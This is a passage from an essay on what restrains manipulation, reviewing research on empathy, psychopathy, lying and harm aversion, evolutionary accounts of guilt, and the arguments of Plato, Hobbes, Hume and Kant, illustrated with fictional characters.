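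Bullying is a better comparison, because it is repeated, deliberate and often partly manipulative. *Relational bullying* means damaging someone's friendships or social standing, for example by spreading rumours or getting others to exclude them. In 1999 Jon Sutton and colleagues suggested that some bullies might be skilled at understanding people, having practised on their victims. Psychologists had previously assumed that bullies were bad at this.

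Imuta, Song and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analytic Review on the Social–Emotional Intelligence Correlates*, combined 128 studies of bullying roles, covering 187,454 children and adolescents. Bullies and the children who joined in with them scored lower on both affective and cognitive empathy, with correlations between -0.11 and -0.22. But they did about as well as other children on tasks that required working out what someone was thinking or feeling. Children who defended victims scored higher on all these measures, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.32. Imuta and colleagues conclude that bullies can take another person's perspective but may care less about what that person thinks or feels.

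That conclusion fits the idea that people use their mind-reading skill for whatever motives they have, but it depends on comparing questionnaires, which researchers mostly used to measure empathy, with performance tests, which they mostly used to measure mind-reading. Bullies might do as well as others on the tests because their understanding is normal, or because short stories about a character's beliefs don't show how well children understand each other in a playground.

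### Whether the questionnaires are to blame

Defenders of empathy can reply that these correlations are weak because questionnaires measure empathy badly. Vachon and colleagues themselves list reliance on a few self-report scales as a limitation of the research. A typical item asks people whether they are often touched by things they see happen. A callous man who thinks he is sensitive will agree, and a kind woman who holds herself to high standards may not.

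Self-report questionnaires are a very poor measure of cognitive empathy. Brett Murphy and Scott Lilienfeld reported in 2019 that people's ratings of their own ability to read others explained only about 1% of the variation in their scores on tests of that ability. Questionnaires that seem to show a lack of cognitive empathy in offenders or bullies may therefore mostly reflect how these people like to describe themselves.

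Affective empathy is harder to check, since no test has a right answer for how Irving feels. David Vachon and Donald Lynam tried to improve on older questionnaires with one that covers both whether people share others' feelings and whether they have the *wrong* feelings, such as amusement at seeing somebody humiliated. The older questionnaires give similar scores to a man who feels nothing when Tonya cries and a man who enjoys it, although the second is more dangerous.

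In *Direct and indirect effects of interpersonal callousness on aggression*, Camara, Sel and colleagues (2025) used this questionnaire and an older one, and came closer than the other studies to measuring manipulation. They surveyed 109 young adults, most of them students, and combined each person's answers about manipulation and callousness into one score. People with higher scores had less affective empathy, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.71 in size, depending on the scale. They were also less inclined to consider other people's points of view (0.39). But scores were not significantly related to how well people thought they understood others' emotions.

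We would expect this pattern if manipulative people understand others about as well as everyone else does but mind less about hurting them. Low affective empathy also went with more *proactive aggression*, meaning aggression used to get something, such as yelling at people to make them do things. In a second study, this link was stronger among people who more readily made excuses for immoral behaviour (moral disengagement), perhaps because they lacked a second restraint as well as empathy.

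A correlation of 0.71 would mean that the two measures share half their variation, compared with Vachon and colleagues' 1.2%. But much of the correlation probably comes from overlap between the questionnaires, as in Glenn and colleagues' study of moral identity. Because Camara and colleagues combined manipulation with callousness, we also can't tell how strongly empathy would have predicted manipulation by itself.

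Other ways of measuring empathy haven't clearly shown that it restrains people either. *Empathic competencies in violent offenders* (Seidel, Pfabigan and colleagues, 2013) used tasks to compare 30 violent offenders with 30 other men. The offenders were less accurate at recognizing emotions, but not significantly worse at taking someone's perspective or at saying how they would feel in an emotional situation. With groups this small, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

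Bad questionnaires probably hide some of the effect of empathy, but there is also reason to expect a weak correlation even with perfect measurement. A lack of empathy removes a restraint without giving anyone a motive to do harm. Many unempathic people have no wish to hurt or use anyone, while people with plenty of empathy still say cruel things when they are angry. The correlation would be more informative among people who all badly wanted something from another person and could get it by hurting that person. Irving is in that position with Tonya, but most people filling in a questionnaire are not.

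### An ability or a habit

Psychopaths should be the clearest example of people whom empathy doesn't restrain. Burghart and Mier combined 72 publications covering 15,016 people and found a correlation of -0.31 between psychopathy and empathy. The correlation was -0.29 for empathic concern, -0.22 for taking other people's perspectives and -0.14 for personal distress. These are among the stronger results in this research, but even the correlation of -0.31 leaves about 90% of the variation in empathy unexplained, and all the empathy scores were self-reported.

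Researchers in the Netherlands found that psychopaths' lack of empathy may depend on what they are trying to do. Medical Xpress' *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* (2013) describes how Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 offenders with psychopathy in Groningen. The men first watched short films of one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way, as they would any film. They then watched the films again while trying to feel what one of the people in them was feeling. Finally, a researcher touched or slapped the men's own hands to see which parts of their brains responded.

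When most people watch somebody in pain, some of the brain regions that respond to their own pain also become active. In the first viewing, these regions responded less in the psychopaths than in a comparison group. In the second, the difference almost disappeared. Valeria Gazzola, one of the researchers, concluded that psychopaths may have a normal capacity for empathy but a weaker tendency to use it.

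The University of Groningen's *People with psychopathy can empathize with others* (2013) suggests that being able to empathize, but not always doing so, could make psychopaths both ruthless and good at seduction. Someone who could empathize to work out what a person wanted, then stop before taking advantage of them, would be a formidable manipulator. But the study showed only that the men's brains responded differently when someone asked them to empathize, not that psychopaths turn empathy on and off this way outside the laboratory.

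Even this depends on what the brain activity means. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls the interpretation "somewhat speculative" because the evidence is purely neural. Shane and Groat (2018) add in *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* that the men might have been working harder to understand the other person's pain without feeling any of it.

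Shane and Groat tried to avoid this problem by asking about people's own emotions. They showed unpleasant pictures to 67 offenders on probation or parole, 15 of whom scored high enough on Hare's checklist to count as psychopaths. When the offenders only watched, the psychopaths' brains responded less than the others' in most regions involved in emotion. When the offenders tried to increase what they were feeling, activity rose in all the groups, and the psychopaths' ratings of their own emotions matched it. Psychopaths therefore seem able to make themselves feel more, but they could be more disturbed by a picture without feeling for the person in it.

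A larger study by Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, found something different. 121 prisoners looked at photographs of painful accidents, such as a finger caught in a door. When the 37 psychopaths among them imagined the accidents happening to themselves, their brains responded normally. When they imagined them happening to somebody else, the response was abnormal. The men with the most callous and manipulative traits had less activity in two regions involved in emotion. Among the psychopaths, these traits also predicted the response in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward. Some of them may therefore have enjoyed the thought of somebody else being hurt, but this is far from certain because that region also responds to other things.

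The studies may disagree because their instructions differed. Decety and colleagues asked the men to imagine the accident happening to someone else, which a man could do coldly, whereas Meffert and colleagues asked them to feel what the other person felt. If so, psychopaths empathize when directly asked to feel what a victim feels, but not when they merely think about the victim.

Empathy does very little to restrain people who empathize only on request, though. Nobody asks Irving to empathize just before he makes Tonya feel guilty. Meffert's colleagues hoped that therapists might be able to help psychopaths make empathizing a habit, but did not yet know how.

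### Empathy for the wrong person

Most people's empathy is partly under their control too. Driver gives the example of a doctor who has to decide which of many injured patients to treat first, and who would be useless if he felt everything they felt. Kant thought we had a duty to visit the sick and the poor, and not to avoid them to spare ourselves painful feelings, which suggests he knew how tempting it was to stay away. A manipulator can similarly spare himself such feelings by not asking how things turned out for his victim.

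Empathy is also weak for people we never see. Smith imagined a humane European hearing that an earthquake had swallowed up China. The man would say how sad it was and sleep soundly, but he would lie awake all night if he were going to lose his little finger the next day. Smith thought the same man would still refuse to let all those people die to save his finger. He credited this to conscience, because he thought fellow-feeling was too weak to overcome such strong self-love. If empathy is this weak at a distance, a salesman who would hate to frighten an old woman in front of him might feel almost nothing when he sends a frightening letter to thousands of pensioners.

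Hume recognized the same bias and thought we could correct for it. Driver explains that, for Hume, we have to judge people's characters from a *general point of view*, setting aside our own attachments as far as we can. Someone who does this may notice that he feels sorry for his brother and not for the stranger his brother cheated, and decide that his feelings are out of proportion. But then his restraint comes partly from his concern for being fair.

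Strong empathy for one person can make people treat others unfairly. In 1995 Batson and colleagues had people listen to an interview with Sheri, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness waiting for a treatment that would make her more comfortable. They could move her up the list, ahead of children who needed the treatment more or had waited longer. About 73% of those encouraged to imagine her feelings moved her up, compared with 33% of those encouraged to stay objective. In a companion experiment, people who favoured someone they felt for agreed that doing so was less fair.

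This could lead to manipulation. A man who felt very sorry for Sheri might exaggerate her symptoms to her doctors, or make them feel guilty about the other list. Someone might also manipulate the person they feel sorry for. Janice's father could be a very empathic man who can't bear the thought of his daughter frightened and alone in New York. If Irving tricks Tonya into staying away from an abusive partner, he may well do it because he feels her pain so strongly.

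Affective empathy is therefore best at preventing manipulation that visibly hurts its target and benefits only the manipulator. It does much less to prevent manipulation that leaves the target happy, affects people far away, or is done by someone who means well.

### Conscientious people with less empathy

Philosophers have also asked whether people need empathy to be moral. Kennett (2002), in *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, compared psychopaths with autistic people. Clinicians have often described autistic people as lacking empathy, yet many autistic people are highly conscientious. Kennett therefore rejected the view, held by many philosophers, that psychopaths are amoral because they lack empathy. She argued that psychopaths are amoral because they lack respect for reasons, including the reasons that other people's interests give us, and that this supports Kant's account of morality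 over Hume's.

One of Kennett's examples is Jim Sinclair, an autistic writer who once met someone sobbing with grief. Sinclair could tell that the person was upset and that he could do something to help, but he didn't know what. He eventually worked out that the person needed to be touched. Kennett thinks he did this because he was trying to do the right thing, whatever that turned out to be.

Bollard (2013), in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, replies that what happened is consistent with Sinclair acting from duty, from a wish to do what people normally do, or from compassion. Bollard also thinks Kennett conflates two kinds of empathy. On her reading of the evidence, autistic people have trouble with cognitive empathy but largely keep affective empathy, while the reverse is true of psychopaths. In one study, parents pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer while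 playing with their children. Autistic children were less likely to notice, but those who noticed responded emotionally and comforted their parents as often as other children did.

If this is right, autistic people are not evidence that people can be moral without affective empathy. However, the evidence is more mixed than Bollard suggests. Brett, Preece and colleagues (2024), in *Empathy and Autism*, surveyed 239 autistic and 690 non-autistic adults. The autistic adults reported less of both kinds of empathy on average, but they also varied more, so the average is a poor guide to any individual. *Impairment of affective and cognitive empathy in high functioning autism* found lower scores for both kinds in 34 autistic people.

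Autism itself may not be the cause of differences in empathy between autistic and other people. About half of autistic people have *alexithymia*, difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions, compared with about 5% of people in general. According to *Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress*, some studies find no difference in empathy once researchers take alexithymia into account, though not all studies agree.

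Other philosophers have drawn a much harsher conclusion than Kennett's from the claim that autistic people lack empathy. Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020), by an autistic author, attributes to Deborah Barnbaum and others the argument that autistic people are not full moral agents because they lack the empathy that moral agency requires. This argument and Kennett's both depend on autistic people in general lacking empathy, which the evidence doesn't show.

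The weak correlations between empathy and harmful behaviour support Kennett's conclusion better than her own examples do. If people needed a lot of empathy to behave decently, those with little would behave much worse than everyone else, but on average they are only slightly more aggressive. This doesn't show that anyone could behave well with no empathy. Some people with little empathy may also have learned to behave well as children, from feelings that have since weakened.

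Driver thinks followers of Hume can accept that people don't need to catch each other's feelings. In her view, they have to care about other people or about doing the right thing, and autistic people plainly do. She also describes Victoria McGeer's suggestion that many autistic people care about rules because they have a strong desire for order. A desire for order is still a desire, so Hume could allow that it restrains someone, even though it has little to do with sympathy.

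Such a person might be safer for Tonya to be around than a very empathic one. If he had a rule against making promises he didn't mean to keep, and hated breaking his rules, he would not falsely promise her a share in his business, however happy the promise would have made her.

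## Is there an instinct against deceiving and harming?

A man who hates breaking his rules may have learned this from strict parents, or he may have inherited a reluctance that they only had to encourage. If everyone inherits some reluctance to deceive or hurt others, even a clever stranger who has argued himself out of every moral belief his parents taught him should still have it.

An aversion looks like an instinct if it appears early in life, exists in very different societies, acts quickly and doesn't depend on reasoning. None of these signs is conclusive. Literate adults read words quickly and automatically, even though they had to learn to read, and innate traits can appear late in development, as beards do. A believable account of how the aversion could have evolved also strengthens the case that it is an instinct.

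### Darwin's swallow

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin argued that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect was about as developed as ours. In his account, such an animal enjoys the company of others, feels some sympathy for them and helps them, but it sometimes gives in to a brief, strong desire, such as hunger or a wish for revenge. The desire fades once satisfied, but the social instincts remain. If the animal can remember what it did, it will feel dissatisfied and resolve to behave differently. In humans, praise, blame and habit then strengthen the resolution.

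Darwin's example was a swallow that abandons her late-hatched chicks because her urge to migrate is stronger than her urge to care for them. Once the journey is over and the urge to migrate has gone, Darwin wrote, she would feel "an agony of remorse" if she had enough mental power to keep picturing her chicks dying of cold and hunger.

On Darwin's account, intelligence strengthens restraint, because a cleverer animal remembers more and can foresee its regret. But the animal's social instincts determine what it regrets. Darwin thought that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

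### How guilt could pay

Darwin said less about why evolution would produce sympathy for animals that are not relatives. The biologist Robert Trivers offered an explanation in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971). Suppose a drowning man has a one in two chance of dying if nobody helps him. If another man tries to rescue him, there is a one in twenty chance that both drown, and otherwise both survive. If the rescued man later does the same for his rescuer, each has exchanged a one in two chance of dying for about a one in ten chance, one in twenty from each rescue.

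However, a man who accepts a rescue and never attempts one does better still. Trivers thought several human emotions evolved to deal with this kind of cheating. Sympathy leads us to help people in serious need, who benefit most and have most reason to be grateful. Anger leads us to punish cheats. Guilt leads a cheat to make amends before he loses a useful partner for good.

Trivers also saw that manipulators can exploit these emotions. If people reward gratitude and forgive the guilty, others can benefit from faking both. He noted that showing anger at someone who has *not* cheated may still get her to make amends, which is more or less how Irving's guilt trips work on Tonya. Natural selection should then favour people who can spot such tricks, and later people who can devise subtler ones. So natural selection probably gave us both guilt and more skill at exploiting it.

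Some people doubt that evolution could favour giving up an advantage. Darwin worried about this too, since a man ready to die for his companions would often leave no children to inherit his character. He suggested that tribes with many such men would defeat other tribes, and that people would learn that helping others usually brings help in return. Biologists still disagree about how much competition between groups matters.

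In Trivers's account, natural selection depends on how a tendency affects reproduction on average over a lifetime, and someone who succeeds in one trick may lose a partner who would have helped him for decades. This explains why people would avoid cheating when it is bad for them, but not why anyone would hold back when he could get away with it.

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that guilt about cheating can benefit the person who feels it. Someone who works out each time whether cheating is safe will sometimes get it wrong, especially since people tend to overvalue immediate rewards. Others will also prefer to deal with a person who would feel terrible about cheating them, if they can recognize him. He loses something whenever he passes up a safe chance to cheat, but he may gain more from the opportunities people offer him because they trust him.

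Feelings can also persist where they bring no benefit. Our taste for sugar evolved when sweet food was scarce, and we still have it now that sweet food is plentiful. Similarly, a reluctance to cheat neighbours might make someone honest with an experimenter he will never see again.

These arguments show that evolution could have produced an aversion to cheating, but they give no reason to expect it to be complete. It would probably be weaker towards outsiders, and a minority of cheats could do well among people who are mostly trusting. Evolutionary explanations are also easy to invent, so the better test is whether people give up gains they could safely take.

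### Lying for a dollar

The economist Uri Gneezy tested this in *Deception: The Role of Consequences* (2005). In his experiment, a sender knew how much money two options would pay each player, and a receiver had to choose one without knowing the payoffs. The sender could tell the receiver either that option A would earn her more or that option B would. Option A always paid the receiver more, and option B always paid the sender more, so a selfish sender had a reason to lie. About 78% of receivers chose the option the sender recommended.

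Gneezy used three sets of payoffs. He also ran a version in which people chose between the options without sending a message or lying. He carried out their choice only 80% of the time, to match the chance that a receiver would follow a message.

| Option A (sender, receiver) | Option B (sender, receiver) | Lied to get B | Chose B when no lie was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 36% | 66% |
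| $5, $15 | $6, $5 | 17% | 42% |
| $5, $15 | $15, $5 | 52% | 90% |

Senders lied less when the lie would cost the receiver ten dollars instead of one, and more when they would gain ten dollars themselves. Concern for the receiver's earnings could explain some of this, but not the gap between the last two columns. In the third version, nine out of ten people would take the extra ten dollars at someone else's expense, but only about half would lie to get it.

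In *Would I Lie to You?* (2009), Sjaak Hurkens and Navin Kartik reexamined the data and argued that the results fit a simpler explanation, in which some people never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer what the lie would get them. If so, the aversion is very strong in some people and absent in others. When Tonya deals with a stranger, knowing the average would help her little, because she would need to know which kind of person he is.

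Hundreds of groups have now run die-roll experiments like Ruffle and Tobol's, so these provide much more data. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 papers in which more than 44,000 people in 47 countries reported die rolls or coin flips that nobody else could see. On a scale where 0 means that everyone told the truth and 1 means that everyone claimed the maximum, the average report was 0.234. For a six-sided die, that is about 4.1, compared with 3.5 for honest reports. People therefore gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

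The most people could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to 50 dollars, with no visible effect on how much they lied. They also didn't become more dishonest with practice, even when they reported up to 60 times. In experiments with repeated coin flips, fewer than one person in twenty claimed to win every time.

The average combines several kinds of behaviour. In the original die-roll experiment, about 39% of people were fully honest, about 20% lied as much as they could, and many of the others lied a little. Abeler and colleagues found that people reported fives too often in almost every experiment, perhaps because a six would have looked suspicious. A wish to *look* honest is partly an external restraint. Agne Kajackaite and Gneezy tested this in 2017 by having people think of a number, roll a die and then say whether their number had come up. Nobody could check which number they had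 thought of, and in this version people did lie more when there was more money to gain.

An aversion to lying seems very widespread. Even in the countries with the most lying, people gave up about half of what they could have gained by lying. But parents everywhere teach their children not to lie, so teaching rather than instinct could explain why the aversion is so common.

### The price of a stranger's pain

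*Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making* (Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2014) measured how much money people would give up to reduce the number of painful electric shocks given to themselves or to an anonymous stranger. Most people gave up more money to spare the stranger than to spare themselves.

In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (2015), Crockett, Siegel and colleagues repeated the experiment with 175 volunteers, some of whom took a drug beforehand. The researchers adjusted the shocks so that each person found them mildly painful but bearable. Everyone made 172 choices, knowing that a computer would pick one at random and carry it out. Neither the stranger nor the experimenters would know who had chosen what.

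The researchers described each person's choices with a number, κ (kappa), for how much weight he gave to pain compared with money. Leaving out an adjustment for the fact that losses feel worse than gains, the value of accepting more shocks for more money was

(1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks.

Someone with a κ of 0 would accept any number of shocks for a profit, while someone with a κ close to 1 would give up a lot of money to avoid a single shock. A person is undecided when the extra money per shock equals κ/(1 − κ), so that amount is the price they put on each shock. In one group that took a placebo, the average price was 35p for a shock to themselves and 44p for a shock to the stranger.

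People who care more about a stranger's pain than their own will still inflict that pain for less than the price of a chocolate bar. The aversion to harming others is real, but Irving could easily overcome it if he wanted something badly.

Citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the effect of the brain chemical serotonin, raised the price to 60p when the pain was the participants' own and 73p when it was the stranger's. Levodopa, which raises dopamine levels, removed the extra concern for the stranger. The effect of levodopa was weaker, but both results suggest that how much people mind causing pain depends partly on brain chemistry, not only on their beliefs.

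The extra concern also depends on whether people stand to gain or lose money. Zhang, Ni and Li (2025), in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, found it when 80 people could earn money by accepting more shocks. When the same people could avoid losing money, they accepted more shocks overall and were no more protective of the stranger than of themselves. In a second study, people who took the hormone oxytocin were more protective of the stranger even when facing a loss. They were also more likely to think of the task as harming someone.

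This could matter a lot for manipulation, because many manipulators are trying to keep something. Irving thinks he is about to lose Tonya, and doesn't see himself as profiting from her unhappiness.

### Hammers, rocks and rubber knives

People might avoid causing harm because they care about the victim, or because the act itself feels horrible. In *Simulating Murder*, Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012) separated these two motives by asking people to do things that looked terrible but were harmless. Participants hit a man's shin with a hammer (he wore a pipe under his trousers), fired a fake gun in his face, drew a rubber knife across his throat, smashed a rubber hand with a rock and smacked a realistic baby doll against a table. The experimenter told them each time that the act was pretend and nobody would get hurt.

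Other participants watched someone else do these things, and a third group did harmless things that took similar effort, such as hammering an imaginary nail. The researchers measured how much people's blood vessels narrowed, a sign of stress. Just beforehand, this narrowing increased by an average of 75 units in those about to perform the pretend violence, compared with 34 in those about to watch it and 29 in those about to do harmless tasks.

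Acting was more stressful than watching, which we wouldn't expect if people were upset only by the thought of a victim in pain. Cushman and colleagues concluded that we also have an aversion to harmful acts themselves. The evidence isn't perfect, because performing in front of strangers may be more stressful than watching, especially when the acts are so odd. Participants also said they felt about equally bad whether they watched or acted, and almost everyone performed the acts, although they knew the acts were harmless.

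To explain how an act could become unpleasant in itself, Cushman and colleagues drew on Blair's idea that children come to dislike hitting because they keep seeing their victims cry. On this view, people inherit a bad feeling at the sight of distress and learn which acts to dread. Miller and Cushman (2013) argue in *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You* that such aversions also strongly influence what we condemn in others.

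Aversions learned this way would attach to acts that usually make people cry. Cushman and colleagues point out that signing an order to torture someone involves the same movements as signing anything else. Typing a manipulative message likewise involves the same movements as typing an honest one.

### Does honesty come first?

If lying is against our instincts, people should be more honest when they have no time to think. Psychologists call this the *Grace* hypothesis. According to the rival *Will* hypothesis, our first impulse is to take what we can, and honesty requires self-control.

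People take longer to lie than to tell the truth. Kristina Suchotzki and colleagues combined over a hundred experiments in *Lying Takes Time* (2017) and found a large difference. But in most such experiments, the researchers told people when to lie. The results show that lying takes more effort, but they don't measure whether people are tempted to lie.

Experiments in which people can choose whether to lie have produced different results. *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (2019), by Nils Köbis and colleagues, combined 73 results from 12,711 people. The experimenters had made people rely more on intuition, for example by rushing them or giving them something else to remember. Relying on intuition made people more dishonest when the lie harmed nobody in particular, such as when the money came from the experimenters' budget. In a group where 40% would otherwise have lied, about 49% would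 lie. When the lie hurt a specific person, relying on intuition had no significant effect.

The second result is more relevant to manipulation, since Irving knows whom he is manipulating. Köbis and colleagues suggest that selfish and kind impulses may cancel out in such cases. However, few of the studies had a specific victim, and results varied widely, so this is only a possibility.

The effect of self-control may also depend on the person. In *Cognitive control increases honesty in cheaters*, Speer, Smidts and Boksem (2020) scanned the brains of 40 people while they compared pairs of pictures. The researchers told participants that each pair had three differences and paid them when they said they had found all three, without asking them to point any out. Some pairs had only one or two differences, so the researchers could tell each time someone cheated by claiming to have found three. None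 of the participants guessed that the study was about honesty.

On average, people cheated on 26% of their opportunities, but the rate varied widely from person to person. Seven people cheated only once or twice, and two passed up only one or two chances. People were also more willing to tell a small lie than a big one, cheating 36% of the time when there were two differences and 16% when there was only one.

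In people who cheated a lot, brain regions involved in self-control were more active when they told the truth. In people who were usually honest, activity in one of these regions was associated with cheating. Speer and colleagues concluded that neither honesty nor dishonesty is everyone's default. Self-control helps people override their usual behavior, whether that is cheating or honesty.

Self-control may help usually honest people to cheat and usually dishonest people to be honest. That would explain why the other studies conflict, since rushing people would make some of them more honest and others less. But Speer and colleagues' earlier study measured self-control only through brain activity and didn't try to change it. It also had only 40 participants, and the usually honest ones provided few examples of cheating to study. *Cognitive control promotes either honesty or dishonesty, depending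 on one's moral default* (Speer, Smidts and Boksem, 2021) found further support by recording electrical activity in the brain. The pattern that appeared when people needed self-control in an unrelated task also helped to predict when they would cheat. This is better evidence that the activity reflects self-control, but researchers would still have to strengthen or weaken people's self-control to show that it has opposite effects on the two groups.

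If the theory is right, honesty is automatic for honest people, probably the way reading is for people who can read. An honest person with a lot of self-control would also be better able to cheat on the rare occasion when he decides it is worth it.

The evidence on speed is mixed for harm too. Neuroscience News' *Automatic Decision-Making Prevents Us Harming Others* describes an experiment by Patricia Lockwood and colleagues in which people learned by trial and error how to avoid electric shocks. When the shocks would go to a stranger, people relied more on repeating what had worked before and less on working out what each choice would lead to. But Crockett and colleagues found that the people who were most protective of strangers also slowed down most when deciding for them. The researchers suggest that people hesitate because they don't know how much a shock will hurt someone else and want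 to be cautious.

### Babies and puppets

The best-known evidence that moral feelings appear early comes from a 2007 experiment by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom. Babies watched a wooden shape with large eyes try to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. The researchers then offered the babies both characters to see which they would reach for. All twelve six-month-olds chose the helper, as did 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds.

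Later attempts to repeat this had mixed results, so 37 laboratories tried together in a collaboration called ManyBabies. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports their results for 567 babies between five and a half and ten and a half months old. About 49% chose the helper, as expected if they were choosing at random. In a comparison version, where the characters pushed a lifeless object, about 56% chose the one that pushed it up, which also didn't differ significantly from chance.

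The study tested so many babies that it would almost certainly have found a preference as strong as the original one if it existed. Babies might still have a weaker preference, or one that shows up in other situations. But the hill experiment no longer counts as proof that people are born with a moral sense.

Even a clear preference for helpers would show only that babies like to be near them, not that babies mind hurting anyone. Children's behavior over the next few years gives little support for an instinct against harming or deceiving. The psychologist Richard Tremblay found that children hit, bite and kick most often at around two or three, and that most gradually learn to stop. Lying starts at about the same age. In 1989, Michael Lewis and colleagues told three-year-olds not to look at a toy and left them alone with it. Nearly all looked, and fewer than half of those admitted it.

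The evidence better fits an inherited readiness to acquire these aversions than an instinct present from the start. People may easily learn to feel bad about hurting and deceiving others, much as they learn to talk. Which acts they feel bad about would then depend on what the people around them treat as hurtful or dishonest. Children get told off for lying and hitting, but few get told off for sulking to get their way.

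### True things that mislead

An aversion to lying would make it harder for Irving to make Tonya a false promise, and an aversion to causing visible distress would make it harder for him to keep guilt-tripping her while she cried in front of him. But many kinds of manipulation involve neither lying nor visible distress.

People can deceive without saying anything false. In *Deception Through Telling the Truth?!* (2009), the economist Matthias Sutter used Gneezy's game and also asked senders what they expected the receiver to do. Some told the truth because they expected the receiver not to believe it. These senders were trying to mislead, but their messages would count as honest in Gneezy's figures.

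People can also easily sidestep an aversion to harm when the harm is out of sight. In a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang, 74% of people turned down an extra dollar when taking it would cost a stranger four. In another version, people didn't know how their choice would affect the stranger but could find out for free by clicking a button, and 44% didn't click it.

Manipulation also often does a kind of harm that bothers people less. Its victims often lose money, time or opportunities. An article in The Psychologist about Crockett's research contrasts how people respond to physical suffering with how selfishly they behave in games about money, even though a lack of money can cause suffering too.

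Suppose Irving sends Tonya every accurate news story he can find about rents and burglaries in the city where she has a job offer, and none about anything good there. He tells no lies, and she thanks him for looking out for her. Neither aversion would stop him, even though he is trying to distort her view of the city so that she will stay. Intelligence may make such cases more common. If a man can think of only one way to keep Tonya in town, and it requires a lie, he has to overcome his reluctance to lie or give up, whereas a cleverer man who is just as reluctant can look for a way that doesn't require lying.

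## What restrains a capable agent whose conscience does not?

Suppose Irving cares nothing for Tonya, feels no guilt and has never minded lying. He might still not manipulate her because he fears what would happen if she found out. The strength of this external restraint depends on how likely she is to find out and how much she and her friends could then do to him, and a cleverer Irving could reduce both.

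### A ring, a fool and a knave

In the second book of Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells a story about a shepherd who finds a ring that can make him invisible. He uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon thinks a just man with such a ring would behave no better than an unjust one, and would "act like a god among men." Moehler makes the same point in modern terms in *Contractarianism*, arguing that people who don't need to fear social sanctions will exploit others.

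A ring of invisibility helps a thief more than a manipulator, who has to talk to people. Glaucon then describes a completely unjust man with a perfect reputation for justice. This man doesn't need the ring, because he can talk his way out of trouble if one of his crimes is discovered.

In much of the rest of the *Republic*, Socrates answers that justice is a kind of health, in which reason governs a person's appetites and temper. A man who took whatever he wanted would end up ruled by his appetites, like a tyrant, and would be miserable despite his power. He would therefore do better to be just even if he had the ring of invisibility. This argument is most convincing about greedy, impulsive people and less convincing about a calm manipulator who wants one thing and stops once he gets it.

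Thomas Hobbes gave a more practical answer in *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). His opponent, whom he calls the Foole, thinks it is reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes replies that an action likely to ruin you doesn't become reasonable because you happen to get away with it. Breaking agreements is likely to ruin you because nobody can survive by his own "strength, or wit" without allies. A man who thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him can join or stay in a group only if its members misjudge him, and Hobbes thinks such a man can't reasonably count on that.

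Hobbes's reply to the Foole may hold for an ordinary cheat, but a good manipulator can predict other people's mistakes. The better he understands people, the more safely he can rely on their errors, so the reply is weaker against a cleverer Foole.

David Hume's version of this character, the *sensible knave* in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), is more careful than the Foole. He agrees that honesty is the best policy as a general rule, and he follows the rule but quietly takes advantage of the exceptions. Hume admitted that it would be hard to find an answer that satisfied a man who thought this reasoning needed one. Someone who feels no reluctance at the thought of villainy has lost one of the main motives for being honest.

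Hume added that knaves give up their peace of mind for things that aren't worth having, and that they tend to overreach. They mean to cheat in moderation, then meet a temptation they can't resist and lose everyone's trust for good. No doubt this happens to many. But in Michels's data, the psychopathic traits associated with lower intelligence were mostly the impulsive ones, so the cleverest knaves may be the least likely to overreach.

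### What a trick is worth

Consider the salesman who frightens elderly customers into buying holiday flats. Suppose he doesn't mind frightening them, and he keeps his commission even if his employer later finds out. Frightening a customer pays him whenever

gain > chance of detection × loss if detected.

An ordinary salesman might make an extra £2,000 by manipulating a customer. If he has a one in four chance of losing his job because her family complains, and losing it would cost him £10,000, his expected loss is £2,500, so he is better off being honest.

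A more skilful salesman works out what a customer fears most and makes an extra £3,000. He also leaves her feeling that buying the flat was her own idea, so the chance of a complaint is only one in ten. His expected loss is £1,000, so he is £2,000 ahead.

Hobbes thought the state must threaten people with a punishment "greater than the benefit they expect" from breaking their agreements. That is enough only if the state catches everyone. To deter the ordinary salesman, the loss must be more than £8,000, four times his gain. For the skilful one, it must be more than £30,000, ten times his gain. To deter a salesman who made £5,000 a time and had a one in a thousand chance of being caught, the loss would have to be more than £5 million, which few salesmen have.

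Somebody will probably catch the skilful salesman eventually, but that does little to restrain him. If both men carried on until a family complained, the ordinary salesman would average four customers, making £8,000 and then losing £10,000. The skilful one would average ten, making £30,000 before losing the same £10,000.

But skill can also give people more to lose, since a persuasive man can probably earn good commissions honestly. If the skilful salesman's job were worth £40,000 to him, his expected loss would be £4,000 and he would do better not to frighten anyone. Intelligence therefore has opposite effects on the calculation, and which is larger depends on the person's other opportunities.

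### A nation of devils

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant claimed that even a nation of devils could set up a state, as long as they were intelligent. Each devil wants laws because he needs protection from the others, but is secretly inclined to exempt himself. A good constitution would set their selfish aims against each other so that they behaved in public as if they had no bad intentions.

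Intelligence helps here, because a stupid devil might not see that he needs the laws. Kant's idea also applies to much of ordinary life. A salesman's competitors may be no more honest than he is, but they have a strong reason to tell his customers how he manipulates them.

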